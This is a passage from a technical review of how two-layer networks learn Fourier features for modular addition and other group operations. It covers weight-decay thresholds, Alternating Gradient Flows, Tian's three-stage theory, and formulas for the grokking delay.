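$$\frac{dx}{dt}=Cx^2-\lambda x.$$

The push from the data is proportional to x² and the decay to x, so they balance at x = λ/C. A frequency that starts above this value grows, and one that starts below it shrinks to zero. In the first case, the solution diverges at

$$t=-\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(1-\frac{\lambda}{C\,x(0)}\right).$$

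With C = 1 and λ = 0.01, the threshold is 0.01. Three starting values develop as follows:

| Time | Start at 0.02 | Start at 0.0125 | Start at 0.009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 0.0125 | 0.0090 |
| 40 | 0.039 | 0.0143 | 0.0086 |
| 65 | 0.237 | 0.0162 | 0.0082 |
| 150 | diverged at 69 | 0.0965 | 0.0067 |
| 300 | – | diverged at 161 | 0.0031 |

Without decay, all three would diverge, at times 50, 80 and 111. Decay eliminates the smallest and widens the gap between the other two divergence times from 30 to 92.

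For unequal coefficients, Wang and colleagues write each one as e^(−λt) times a new variable. The new variables obey the equations without decay in a rescaled time, (C/λ)(1 − e^(−λt)), which never reaches C/λ. A frequency survives only if it would diverge before this rescaled time reaches C/λ. The time it needs depends on all three starting sizes and on the phase misalignment, defined here as the angle between W's phase and the sum of the phases of U and V. A neuron shrinks away if none of its frequencies survives, and if several do, the one that diverges first dominates.

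The misalignment again tends to zero in a frequency that diverges, but a dying frequency can stay partly misaligned.

As in the equations without decay, the divergence occurs only in the small-weight approximation, not in the network. The argument that one frequency takes over a neuron still depends on this divergence, because the proof compares a leading frequency whose magnitude has become infinite with rivals whose magnitudes are still finite.

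### Four strengths of weight decay

Wang and colleagues trained 2,000 neurons with GELU, a smooth activation function similar to ReLU, on 80 percent of the table for p = 113. They replaced 10 percent of the training labels with random ones.

| Weight decay λ | Correct training labels | Random training labels | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | fitted | fitted | 0% accuracy |
| 0.0001 | almost all fitted | almost all fitted | almost 100% accuracy |
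| 0.0005 | fitted | forgotten | high accuracy |
| 0.001 | training fails | training fails | training fails |

The first row is hard to explain with a threshold. At λ = 0 the threshold is zero, so every frequency should grow, yet the network only memorized. Tian derives another role for weight decay that may explain this. Once the output layer has fitted the training data, the gradient reaching the hidden layer is roughly proportional to the weight decay, so without decay the features stop developing. In Tian's runs with p = 71, networks trained on 40 percent of the pairs grokked with a decay of 0.0002 but not without decay.

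Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, had already found a similar sequence using quadratic neurons, p = 97 and a squared-error loss. As weight decay increased, their networks went from fitting both the rule and the wrong labels, to fitting only the rule, to fitting neither. However, their networks could generalize without any decay, even when 35 percent of the labels were wrong.

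Doshi and colleagues' experiments with the strongest weight decay give some independent support for a size threshold. The networks first generalized, then fell back to random guessing as their weights shrank toward zero. This collapse happened with quadratic neurons but not with ReLU, as expected if the gradient from the data shrinks with the square of the weights while decay shrinks only in proportion to them. The collapse also required an adaptive optimizer. Doshi and colleagues expect that ordinary gradient descent would settle where the gradient and decay balance.

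In the GELU networks, Wang and colleagues tracked each neuron's weight norm and its Fourier sparsity, the share of its power in its strongest frequency. Between epochs 10 and 2,000, most neurons shrank toward zero, while a few grew and became highly sparse. When the group compared the 100 sparsest neurons with the 100 least sparse, they found that the loss gradient mainly enlarged the sparse ones, and that nearly all of this effect came from correctly labeled examples. These measurements link size to sparsity, but they don't show that the survivors started above the threshold. Testing that would require calculating each neuron's divergence time from its starting weights and comparing the predicted survivors with the actual ones.

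Whole neurons may also be too coarse a unit of analysis. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained ReLU networks on data with up to 80 percent of the labels wrong. Keeping only the strongest frequency in every neuron raised test accuracy to nearly 100 percent, while removing whole neurons helped much less. Even neurons that contributed to the rule had stored wrong labels in their weaker frequencies.

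### Predicted and real gradients

Wang and colleagues compared the gradient in their equations with the real one by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. The similarity was at least 0.9, both with the joint probabilities of the actual training set and with the ideal shifts. But cosine similarity ignores length, and the threshold depends on the size of the data's push relative to decay. Neurons with large gradients also dominate the comparison.

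A second check used the full table for p = 7 and 50 neurons, with the real network and the simplified equations starting from the same weights. About half of the neurons settled on a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93 percent of those. With three possible frequencies, random guessing would be right a third of the time.

This is good evidence for how a neuron's frequency is selected, but it is little evidence about survival, because weight decay was far too weak to eliminate many neurons. With the decay of 0.0001 used in this check, the formula λ/C gives a threshold of about 0.006, while a typical Fourier coefficient started near 0.37.

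### Small weights and missing pairs

The shifts are exact only for a complete table with correct labels. If the network trains on a share ρ of the pairs and a share α of those have random labels, the push from the data is on average 1 − α times its full-table value. Around this average there is a sampling error, whose variance Wang and colleagues bound by a constant times

$$\frac{(1-\rho)+\alpha}{\rho\,p^3}\left(\sigma'^2\epsilon^2+\sigma''^2\epsilon^4\right),$$

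where ε is the size of the weights and σ′ the slope of the activation at zero. The error shrinks in absolute terms as p grows. But its typical size is proportional to ε, while the push that the theory keeps is proportional to ε². Making the weights smaller therefore makes the error relatively larger, unless the activation is flat at zero, as a quadratic one is.

The effect is large in the GELU experiment, where the weights start near 0.022. For typical values at the start of training, the sampling error is about 20 times as large as the push in the equations, and decay at λ = 0.0001 is about seven times as large as the push. Taken literally, the threshold implies that every neuron in this network would be eliminated, yet the network generalized.

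A likely explanation is that the sampling error enlarges the weights first. This error is proportional to the weights, as decay is, so it can enlarge them without a minimum starting size. Early memorization could then lift some frequencies above the threshold. As a neuron becomes periodic, the products v[b]w[c] also add up instead of mostly canceling, which strengthens the push that the theory describes. The optimizer, Adam, departs from gradient flow too. Wang and colleagues don't claim that their approximation holds throughout training. *Context Staircase* (2026) extends the signatures to higher orders, whose effects on the embeddings appear later in training.

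Networks that start with large weights need a different analysis. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, studied 200 ReLU neurons that fitted four data points within about 450 epochs, while their features hardly changed. Decay then shrank the neurons and kept a small residual error from vanishing, which slowly turned their weights toward a few shared directions. The neurons' sizes had nearly stabilized by epoch 16,000, but their directions kept converging. In this setting, features are selected after the network fits the data, so a threshold on starting size doesn't describe the selection.

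A neuron can also die without weight decay, or survive without specializing in a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) analyzes one ReLU neuron trained without decay on the full addition table. With positive probability, the random start leads the neuron to switch off permanently. From some other starts, it memorizes a single pair and keeps growing, with its power spread equally over all frequencies. The proof doesn't cover activations that are positive everywhere.

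### Why random labels are learned faster at first

Wang and colleagues found that, in the first 100 epochs, the loss on randomly labeled examples fell faster than the loss on correctly labeled ones. Liu and Lu had reported the same pattern for accuracy. This is surprising, since random labels follow no rule.

Wang and colleagues explain it by counting how often examples that share an input number also share a label. While the weights are small, training on one example also lowers the loss on others with the same label, especially if they share an input number. Two correctly labeled examples with the same number in the same position never have the same label, because a + b and a + b′ leave the same remainder only if b = b′. In a full table, each example has 2(p − 1) neighbors that share a number with it in the same position. A randomly labeled example matches each neighbor's label with probability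 1/p, so it has about two matches on average. A correctly labeled example can match only randomly labeled neighbors, which gives about 2α matches, or 0.2 with 10 percent noise. The difference is largest when noise is rare, as Liu and Lu had observed.

A test on multiplication also supported the explanation. The network learned products of numbers from 1 to 61, with the pairs divided among the moduli 59, 60 and 61. Modulo 60, different products in the same row of the multiplication table often leave the same remainder, as 5 × 15 and 13 × 15 do. The loss on the modulo 60 pairs fell markedly faster than the loss on the other two groups.

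Liu and Lu offer a rival explanation, in which the smaller group of examples gets a larger push per example when each step uses the whole training set. In another experiment, whose results fit both accounts, Wang and colleagues took the wrong labels from a second table that contains every label once in each row and column, so that matches occur only between correct and wrong labels. The wrong labels led when they made up less than half of the training set, and the correct labels led otherwise. Uniformly random labels distinguish between the accounts better, because the collision count favors them at any noise level. Wang and colleagues saw them lead at almost every level they tried.

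Evidence from outside arithmetic is weak. On MNIST digits with 5 percent wrong labels, Liu and Lu measured 10.9 percent accuracy on the wrong labels and 2.9 percent on the correct ones after one epoch. With ten digits, guessing would give about 10 percent. By the second epoch, accuracy on the correct labels was 46 percent.

### Predicting the features for exclusive-or

The same method can predict features for other operations. Bitwise exclusive-or (XOR) compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ, so 5 (101) and 3 (011) give 6 (110). For a fixed first number, the joint probabilities again form a rearrangement of the 64 numbers from 0 to 63. All these rearrangements share a set of eigenvectors, the Walsh–Hadamard patterns. Each pattern is based on some of the six binary digits, and its value at a number is +1 if those digits contain an even count of ones and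 −1 if the count is odd. A pattern's value at the answer is the product of its values at the two inputs, so multiplication replaces the trigonometric identities used for addition.

Wang and colleagues trained a network on XOR and saw neurons concentrate on single patterns as they grew. In many neurons, the same pattern dominated all three lists of weights. The method had identified these patterns from the table of answers before training.

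He, Wang and colleagues (2026) had already proved a more general version of this result in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. Their proof applies to quadratic networks trained on the full table of any finite group operation, such as XOR or modular addition. From almost every random start, their simplified training equations lead each neuron to a single irreducible representation, the general counterpart of a frequency. The theorem also covers operations where the order of the inputs matters. The rearrangements for these operations have no complete set of common eigenvectors, so the method of Wang and colleagues cannot split training into independent frequencies.

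## Features learned in turn from the remaining error

The small-weight equations stop applying once a neuron is large enough to change the network's output. In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues model training past that point. Their procedure, AGF, approximates gradient flow in a two-layer network as a repeated cycle. Neurons with tiny weights grow independently until one of them becomes large. The large neurons then reduce the error as far as they can, and the tiny ones continue to grow in response to the remaining error.

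AGF describes networks whose weights start very close to zero. The loss of such a network often has long plateaus separated by sudden drops. On each plateau the network is near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. Researchers use the term "saddle-to-saddle learning" for training that moves from one such point to the next.

### Dormant and active neurons

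A neuron is dormant while its weights are near zero and active once they are large. Dormant neurons add almost nothing to the output, so the residual error r(x) depends only on the active ones. How fast a dormant neuron grows depends on how well its own output matches that error. Kunin and colleagues measure the match by the utility,

$$\mathcal U(\theta)=\text{average over } x \text{ of } f_\theta(x)\cdot r(x),$$

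where θ is the list of the neuron's input and output weights and f_θ is its contribution to the output.

Let m be the norm of θ and θ̄ = θ/m its direction. Close to zero, the utility is proportional to m^κ, where κ is the number of weights multiplied together in the neuron's output. A linear neuron has κ = 2, and a quadratic one has κ = 3 because its input weights enter twice. In units of time that absorb the learning rate, gradient flow becomes

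$$\frac{d\bar\theta}{dt}=m^{\kappa-2}\,P\,\nabla\mathcal U(\bar\theta),\qquad \frac{dm}{dt}=\kappa\, m^{\kappa-1}\,\mathcal U(\bar\theta).$$

P removes the part of the gradient that points along θ̄, so the first equation changes only the neuron's direction. The neuron turns toward higher utility, and it grows faster when its utility is higher.

The neuron becomes active when m reaches 1. Integrating the second equation gives the jump time T:

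$$\int_0^T \kappa\,\mathcal U(\bar\theta(t))\,dt=\begin{cases}-\ln m(0) & \text{if } \kappa=2,\\[4pt] \dfrac{m(0)^{2-\kappa}-1}{\kappa-2} & \text{if } \kappa>2.\end{cases}$$

At the first jump, AGF moves that neuron to the active group and lets the whole group follow gradient flow to a minimum of the loss. This takes so little time compared with the plateau that AGF treats it as instantaneous. Every dormant neuron then has a new utility, computed from the new error. The dormant neurons keep the norms and directions they have reached, so one that almost jumped first has an advantage in the next round. An active neuron can also shrink toward zero and become dormant again.

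### Two neurons with constant utility

Suppose two quadratic neurons start with norm 0.01 and already point in their best directions, with utilities 0.5 and 0.4. Each norm then follows dm/dt = 3𝒰m², and the jump time is

$$T=\frac{1/m(0)-1}{3\,\mathcal U}=\frac{33}{\mathcal U},$$

or 66 for the first neuron and 82.5 for the second.

| Time | Norm with utility 0.5 | Norm with utility 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
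| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 33 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| 60 | 0.100 | 0.036 |
| 66 | 1 (active) | 0.048 |
| 75 | active | 0.100 |
| 82.5 | active | 1 (active) |

The second jump comes at time 82.5 only if the first neuron leaves the second one's utility unchanged. If the first neuron removes half of the error that the second responds to, the second's utility drops to 0.2 at time 66, and its jump moves to 99. If it removes all of that error, the second neuron stays dormant.

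A slightly larger starting norm would have reversed the order. A neuron with utility 0.4 and a starting norm of 0.0125 jumps at time 65.8, just before the competing neuron. This holds however small the starting weights are, because for κ = 3 the jump time is nearly proportional to 1/m(0), and a 25 percent larger starting norm always makes up for a 20 percent lower utility.

For κ = 2, the jump time depends on the starting norm only through its logarithm. With the same utilities and starting norms, the neurons jump at 4.6 and 5.8, and the slower one would need to start 2.5 times as large to catch up. That factor grows without limit as the starting weights shrink, so in the limit only the utilities determine the order. But the steps are less distinct, because the second neuron has already reached a norm of 0.40 when the first jumps, compared with 0.048 in the cubic case. Reducing that norm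 to 0.05 would require a starting norm of about 3 × 10⁻⁷.

### Frequencies in order of the encoding

To apply AGF to modular addition, Kunin and colleagues generalize the one-hot encoding. They choose a list x of p numbers with mean zero and represent each number a by x shifted by a places. Given a and b, the network has to output x shifted by a + b places. Each of its quadratic neurons has separate input weights u and v and output weights w. The network trains on all p² pairs with squared error and no weight decay.

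For odd p, the utility of a dormant neuron at the start is

$$\mathcal U=\frac{4}{p^3}\sum_{k=1}^{(p-1)/2}|\hat x_k|^3\,|\hat u_k|\,|\hat v_k|\,|\hat w_k|\cos D_k.$$

The hats denote Fourier coefficients, and D_k is the phase misalignment, adjusted for the phase of the encoding. This is the same sum of cubic terms that drives the race inside a single neuron, except that each term now carries a weight |x̂_k|³. A neuron with norm 1 that puts all its weight on frequency k in the best proportions has utility

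$$\mathcal U_k^*=\sqrt{\frac{2}{27p^3}}\;|\hat x_k|^3.$$

Doubling a Fourier coefficient of the encoding therefore makes the utility eight times as large.

For the second half of the cycle, Kunin and colleagues assume that a group of neurons activates at once, all with the same frequency k. Six neurons are enough to reproduce that frequency's part of the target exactly, which lowers the loss by |x̂_k|²/p. The new utility is the old sum without the term for frequency k. The next group then forms at the frequency with the next largest coefficient, and the process repeats until the network has learned every frequency. 3p neurons are enough to learn them all.

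Kunin and colleagues tested this with p = 20, 18 neurons, and an encoding made of three waves. The predicted loss levels follow from the coefficients. The times in this table are calculated for neurons that start with norm 0.01 and point exactly at their frequency.

| Frequency | Coefficient | Best utility | Jump time | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.04 | 10.8 | 6.56 | 1.56 |
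| 3 | 5 | 0.38 | 86.8 | 1.56 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.048 | 694 | 0.31 | 0 |

The trained network learned frequencies 1, 3 and 5 in that order. Its neurons ended up in three groups, one per frequency, with different phases within each group. A numerical simulation of AGF from the same starting weights closely matched the growth of each frequency in the output.

The jump times in the table leave out the time neurons take to turn, which the simulation includes. For κ = 2, neurons turn so much faster than they grow that this time becomes negligible as the starting weights shrink. For κ = 3, shrinking the starting weights slows turning and growth by the same factor. The formula for modular addition is therefore only a lower bound on the jump time, and the experiment supports the procedure more than the formula. The experiment also tested an easy case, since each coefficient was twice the next and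 the best utilities differed by factors of eight.

In this setting, learning one frequency does not reduce the error that another can remove, so learning frequency 1 leaves the utility of frequency 3 unchanged. The frequencies could still compete for neurons, because a narrow network may run out of dormant neurons before it has learned every frequency. That would limit how many frequencies survive, but it implies that wider networks keep more of them. McCracken and colleagues found instead that widening the hidden layer tended to leave fewer.

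### When every coefficient is equal

The Fourier coefficients of a one-hot vector all have magnitude 1. Subtracting the mean removes the constant coefficient and leaves the others unchanged. Every frequency then has the same maximum utility, and each lowers the loss by 1/p. For p = 113, the loss would fall from 56/113 to zero in 56 equal steps, and the task does not determine which frequency is learned first.

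The outcome must depend on the starting weights. A neuron with p = 113 has 339 weights, so the norms of different neurons vary by only about 4 percent. The share of a neuron's weight at one frequency, and the phase misalignment there, vary much more. In the theory of He and colleagues, these same random quantities determine which frequency wins within each neuron. When they later trained networks on addition with several moduli at once, the winning frequencies were spread evenly over the neurons, as expected from a random draw.

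Equal utilities should also make the staircase less distinct. With many neurons, each frequency probably has a few that start unusually well placed, so the first jumps for different frequencies come close together. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) report in *Sequential Group Composition* that features of similar strength tend to be learned simultaneously, and they space the coefficients apart when they want clear plateaus. Their theorem on the order of learning requires the utilities to differ, so it does not apply to one-hot modular addition with a prime modulus.

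A trainable embedding differs because its random starting values already contain some frequencies more strongly than others. Ding and colleagues found a correlation between a frequency's starting signal and its survival, which resembles the AGF ordering. But the theorems do not apply to their networks, because a random embedding is not a set of shifted copies of one list and it changes during training.

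### What is proved and what is conjectured

Kunin and colleagues prove that AGF matches gradient flow in one setting, the diagonal linear network. The network's output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each weight is a product β_i = u_i v_i. Pesme and Flammarion had already worked out the sequence of saddle points for gradient flow in such networks as the starting weights shrink to zero. AGF converges to the same sequence and the same jump times.

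Learning one feature in this network can reduce the error left for another to fit. In suitably rescaled time, feature i activates when the gradient on β_i, summed over time, reaches 1 in absolute value. Suppose two inputs have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5 with each other, and their correlations with the target are 1 and 0.9. The first feature activates at time 1 and grows to β₁ = 1. This cuts the gradient on the second from 0.9 to 0.4, so the second activates at time 1.25 instead of 1.11. β₁ then falls to 0.73 as β₂ grows to 0.53. If the inputs had a correlation of 0.9, learning the first feature would reduce the second's gradient to zero, and the second would never activate.

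The proof assumes a particular starting direction for each pair of weights. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) extends the saddle-to-saddle result to more general two-layer diagonal networks, and to deep ones with generic starting directions.

For ordinary two-layer linear networks, Kunin and colleagues only conjecture that AGF gives the right limit. Their simulations agree with the conjecture, including in cases where the inputs are correlated in a way earlier formulas did not cover. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) has since proved saddle-to-saddle behavior in a limit of small starting weights. If ρ is the starting scale, a mode of strength s appears at about time ln(1/ρ)/(2s). The logistic equation for deep linear networks gives the same time for a mode whose strength starts at ρ.

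For modular addition, the proofs cover separate steps of the cycle, but nobody has proved that gradient flow follows the whole sequence. The abstract still describes the result as a complete characterization of the training dynamics. Two of the supporting claims are also too strong.

Every frequency with a nonzero coefficient is a local maximum of the utility, contrary to the claim that only the frequency with the largest coefficient is. If a neuron that uses only frequency 3 moves a small amount ε of its weight to frequency 1, it loses utility in proportion to ε² and gains only in proportion to ε³. Such a neuron stays at frequency 3 even when frequency 1 would give higher utility. In the experiment with p = 20, a neuron should settle on frequency 3 if its component there starts more than eight times as large as its component at frequency 1, other things being equal. The network can still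 learn features in the predicted order, because neurons at the strongest frequency still grow fastest. But this requires enough neurons to start near each frequency, and a small network could miss the strongest one at first.

The other claim is that active neurons keep exactly one frequency while they minimize the loss. The squared terms in a quadratic neuron's output can push a neuron at frequency k toward 3k until the group's phases make those terms cancel. Marchetti and colleagues assume the single-frequency claim and prove it only for the part of the loss that involves products of the inputs. In their runs, it held more closely when the starting weights were smaller.

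AGF also has no weight decay and no held-out pairs, so it cannot produce grokking.

### Tian's three stages

Tian derives a similar sequence for networks that memorize first. The networks have two layers, one-hot inputs and a squared-error loss, and they train on only part of the table.

In the first stage, lazy learning, the output layer fits the training pairs using the hidden layer's initial random features. Weight decay leaves a small error, which carries information about the correct answers back to the hidden neurons.

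That information starts the second stage, independent feature learning. Each neuron, with input weights w, climbs the energy function

$$\mathcal E(w)=\tfrac12\Big\|\sum_x \tilde y(x)\,\sigma(w\cdot x)\Big\|^2,$$

where ỹ is the target minus its average over the training pairs. This energy is closely related to the AGF utility. If a neuron could choose the best output weights of norm 1 at the start of training, its energy would be proportional to the square of its utility. The two theories therefore favor the same features, even though the features in AGF begin to grow while the error is still at full size, and in Tian's theory they grow from what memorization has left over.

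With quadratic neurons and the full table for odd p, all single-frequency peaks of this energy have height p/16, so in Tian's theory too, the starting weights determine the frequency. When p is even, the one exception is the pattern that alternates between +1 and −1, whose peak has height p/8. This corresponds to a utility √2 times as large, the same factor given by the formula of Marchetti and colleagues.

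Tian's requirement of about p log p training pairs comes from a bound showing that these peaks survive with probability at least 1 − δ if the number of random pairs is at least a constant times p ln(p/δ). For p = 71 and δ = 0.01, p ln(p/δ) is about 630, compared with 5,041 possible pairs. Because the constant is unspecified, experiments can test how the requirement grows with p but not its absolute size.

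The third stage, interactive feature learning, begins when the neurons have changed enough to affect one another.

### Similar neurons and missing frequencies

Let f_j be the list of neuron j's outputs on all training pairs, with the average removed, and let F be the matrix with these lists as columns. Once the output layer has adapted to the current features, the push on neuron j depends on the mixture

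$$\sum_l B_{jl}\,f_l,\qquad B=(F^{\mathsf T}F+\lambda I)^{-1},$$

where λ is the weight decay. If no two neurons overlap, B is diagonal and each neuron responds only to its own activity. Now suppose that there are two neurons, that f₁ and f₂ have length 1 and overlap 0.8, and that λ is tiny. The mixture for neuron 1 is proportional to f₁ − 0.8f₂, which is perpendicular to f₂. Neuron 1 responds only to the part of its activity that neuron 2 does not duplicate. Tian describes this as repulsion between similar features. With more neurons, B_jl is negative when f_j and f_l still overlap after allowing for what all the other neurons can reproduce.

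Xu (2026), in *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in*, tested this sign rule in Tian's setup with p = 71 and 2,048 quadratic neurons. Among the 200 most similar pairs of neurons, the median share that followed the rule over five seeds rose from 86.5 percent at epoch 50 to 98.5 percent at epoch 300. In one run with ReLU neurons, the share reached 100 percent. Xu concludes that the mechanism becomes observable during training and does not depend on the activation function.

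The percentages cannot show when repulsion begins, however. The rule follows from the formula for B by matrix algebra, so it holds for any activations at any time. Xu used a simplified version that is easier to compute, and the same algebra makes that version exact as well:

$$f_j^{\mathsf T}\big(I-FBF^{\mathsf T}\big)f_l=-\lambda^2B_{jl}\qquad (j\neq l).$$

Any shortfall from 100 percent must come from numerical error. Xu's similarity measurements are more informative. The median cosine similarity of the 200 most similar pairs rose from 0.20 at epoch 50 to 0.64 at epoch 300, so any repulsion did not stop these neurons from becoming more alike. This is unsurprising because 2,048 neurons share 35 frequencies. Neurons with the same frequency can still differ in phase, and repulsion might help spread the phases, but neither Tian nor Xu tests this.

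In Tian's runs with these settings, most pairs of neurons barely overlapped, and F^T F stayed diagonal to within about 8 percent throughout training. This supports the assumption that neurons learn independently and suggests that interactions had only a small effect in such wide networks.

Learned features can also redirect the error toward those still missing. Tian proves that when quadratic neurons have learned only some of the frequencies, the gradient changes so that the energy has peaks only at the missing ones. Removing a learned frequency from the utility in AGF leads to the same conclusion. Neurons that have not yet settled on a frequency can then learn the missing ones.

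This matters most in narrow networks. If neurons picked among 35 frequencies independently and at random, it would take about 145 of them on average to cover every frequency. Tian shows that 2p − 2 neurons, or 140 for p = 71, can represent the whole solution if their features are suitably varied, whereas a network with one neuron per pair would need 5,041. Random choice alone would often leave a 140-neuron network missing some frequencies. Tian also argues that the Muon optimizer helps neurons learn the missing ones because it strengthens update directions that few neurons have taken. In experiments, Muon did help when hidden neurons were scarce.

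In Tian's theory, the remaining error keeps pushing neurons toward any frequency the network hasn't learned. A network with enough neurons and data should therefore learn all of them, as the two-layer networks of He and colleagues did. This makes it harder to explain why many networks end up with only a few frequencies. The theory also doesn't predict when training moves from one stage to the next, which Tian lists as a limitation.

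### Longer sums and other groups

Marchetti and colleagues extend AGF from sums of two numbers to sequences of any length and from modular addition to any finite group. A group is a set of elements with a reversible rule for combining them, such as the rotations and reflections of a triangle, where order matters. The network takes L elements as input and must output their combined result. Its activation is a polynomial of degree L, so a neuron can multiply all L inputs.

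The features are the group's irreducible representations, which for modular addition are the frequencies. A representation assigns a matrix to each element, and n is the size of that matrix. At each round, AGF selects the unlearned representation with the largest value of

$$\frac{\|\hat x\|^{L+1}}{(Cn)^{(L-1)/2}},$$

where ‖x̂‖ measures how strongly the encoding contains the representation, and C is 1 if the representation is real and 2 if it is complex. With two numbers the power is 3, as before. With five it is 6, so a coefficient twice as large gives 64 times the utility instead of eight.

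A one-hot encoding makes ‖x̂‖ equal to 1 for every representation, but n can still determine which is learned first. For the triangle group, a representation with n = 1 that distinguishes rotations from reflections has an advantage over the one with n = 2 of 1.4 when L = 2 and 4 when L = 5. In the experiments, the network learned the smaller representation first, and the time between learning the two grew with L. Marchetti and colleagues also raised the starting scale from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻³ as L increased, so the runs differed in more than sequence length.

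Longer sequences need far more neurons. A neuron that raises a sum to the power L produces many unwanted terms besides the product of all inputs, and other neurons have to cancel them. For addition modulo p with odd p, a width of

$$(L+1)\,2^{L-1}\,\frac{p-1}{2}$$

is enough. With p = 11, that is 30 neurons for two numbers and 1,120 for six. The exponential factor is unavoidable for neurons of this type. In 2,205 training runs with group sizes from 2 to 22, the width at which networks learned the task perfectly was consistent with this formula. Somewhat narrower networks often reached a low loss with partial solutions, and their training tended to be unstable.

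Other activations mostly behaved as the theory suggests. A smooth function is approximately polynomial near zero, so it should work if its expansion there has a term of degree L. GELU has such a term for L = 2 and tanh has one for L = 3, and both gave learning curves like those of the polynomial networks. When Marchetti and colleagues instead used tanh for L = 2 and GELU for L = 3, the networks seemed to learn several features at once. ReLU networks learned features in a similar order to the polynomial networks, although the expansion argument does not apply to them.

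Deeper networks can avoid the exponential width by combining elements two at a time. Marchetti and colleagues construct a recurrent network that does this in L − 1 steps and a feedforward one that does it in about log₂ L layers. These constructions show that efficient solutions exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Recurrent networks trained on one family of groups did learn representations one at a time, with weights that resembled the construction. AGF covers only two-layer networks, so it leaves out the networks with trainable embeddings or additional hidden layers, where only a few frequencies survive.

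## What sets the length of the delay

Tian's theory does not specify when training moves from one stage to the next, but two papers from 2026 give formulas for how long a network takes to generalize after it has fitted its training data. Pracher and colleagues derive the delay from features that keep changing after the fit. In *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock*, Kim derives a very similar delay for a model whose features never change. In both formulas, the delay, measured in updates, is proportional to 1/(ηλ), where η is the learning rate and λ the weight decay.

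### The error that weight decay leaves behind

Pracher and colleagues assume a squared-error loss and a network whose output is multiplied by c^D when every weight is multiplied by c. A ReLU network with one hidden layer and no constant terms has D = 2. Let J be the matrix of gradients of the training outputs f, so that the tangent kernel is K = JJᵀ, and let r = y − f be the residual error. Gradient flow with weight decay gives

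$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=J^{\mathsf T}r-\lambda\theta,\qquad \frac{dr}{dt}=-Kr+\lambda J\theta.$$

The scaling property implies that Jθ = Df = D(y − r). Substituting this removes the weights from the second equation:

$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-(K+D\lambda)\,r+D\lambda\,y.$$

While K stays constant, the error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue Λ no longer shrinks to zero but settles at a fraction Dλ/(Λ + Dλ) of the target. With D = 2 and λ = 0.001, the remaining error is 0.2 percent of the target for Λ = 1 and 17 percent for Λ = 0.01. The remaining fraction is therefore largest for patterns that the current features represent poorly.

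This error also changes the features. Take one pattern u across the training outputs, made from a single frequency of the target, and from here on let r and y be the components of the error and target along it. Let Λ be the squared length of the gradient of the output along u, which measures how easily training can change the output in that direction. Pracher and colleagues call it the task-aligned kernel strength. For D = 2, it is quadratic in the weights, so weight decay shrinks it at rate 2λ. The error pushes the weights along the same gradient, which changes Λ at a rate proportional to r. The result is a two-variable system:

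$$\frac{dr}{dt}=-(\Lambda+2\lambda)r+2\lambda y,\qquad \frac{d\Lambda}{dt}=a\,r-2\lambda\Lambda.$$

The coefficient a measures how much a correction along u strengthens the kernel along u. Pracher and colleagues assume that a is positive and roughly constant after the fit. The scaling property does not imply that it is positive.

### The slow limit

If the error settles much faster than Λ changes, it is always close to 2λy/(Λ + 2λ). Putting this value into the second equation leaves

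$$\frac{d\Lambda}{dt}=2\lambda\left(\frac{ay}{\Lambda+2\lambda}-\Lambda\right).$$

The strength converges to Λ* = −λ + √(λ² + ay). A pattern absent from the target has y = 0, so its strength decays to zero.

For weak decay, 2λ is negligible beside Λ, and the equation becomes linear in Λ²:

$$\frac{d(\Lambda^2)}{dt}=4\lambda(ay-\Lambda^2),\qquad \Lambda^2=ay\left(1-e^{-4\lambda t}\right)$$

for a start near zero. The strength reaches 90 percent of its final value when Λ² reaches 81 percent of ay, so e^(−4λt) = 0.19 and

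$$t=\frac{\ln(1/0.19)}{4\lambda}\approx\frac{0.415}{\lambda}.$$

The time unit absorbs the learning rate, so this is 0.415/(ηλ) updates. In an illustrative case with a = y = 1, λ = 0.001 and a starting strength of 0.2, the slow equation gives these values:

| Time | Kernel strength Λ | Residual error r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.0099 |
| 50 | 0.46 | 0.0043 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.0033 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.0027 |
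| 400 | 0.90 | 0.0022 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.0020 |

The strength grows fivefold while the training output changes by less than one percentage point.

The two equations cannot describe both the initial fit and the slow rise with the same value of a. Without decay, Λ²/2 + ar stays constant. If the output starts at zero, r starts at y, and Λ² grows by 2ay by the end of the fit. Λ is then at least 41 percent above its resting value, so it would slowly fall after the fit. A slow rise requires a to be smaller during the fit than afterwards.

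In the smallest example, an output uv with equal weights, a is 2Λ, so the coupling is weak while the feature is small. The second equation then becomes dΛ/dt = 2Λ(r − λ), the growth law of the two-feature model. That model's delay contains the logarithm of the starting sizes, which is missing from the formula with constant a. Pracher and colleagues show how to calculate a from a measured run, but do not report a measured value.

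### Boundaries in two grids of networks

Pracher and colleagues relate kernel strength Λ to test accuracy by assuming that the network generalizes when Λ passes a threshold Λ_g. The network may get individual test pairs right at different values of Λ, but if those values are close together, a smooth rise in Λ produces a sudden jump in accuracy.

A run with T updates can then fail in four ways. It may end before Λ reaches the threshold. Strong decay may hold Λ* below the threshold or prevent the network from fitting its training data. Large steps may make training unstable.

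They tested these limits with an 84 by 90 grid of learning rates and weight decays, or 7,560 networks in all. Each had 256 ReLU neurons and trained on addition modulo 23 for 24,000 updates, using 368 of the 529 pairs. All started from the same weights. Up to the normalization of the loss, the limits have these forms and positions:

| Limit | Predicted condition for success | Position in the grid |
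|---|---|---|
| Number of updates | η above a constant divided by λT, for weak decay | η ≈ 0.00011/λ |
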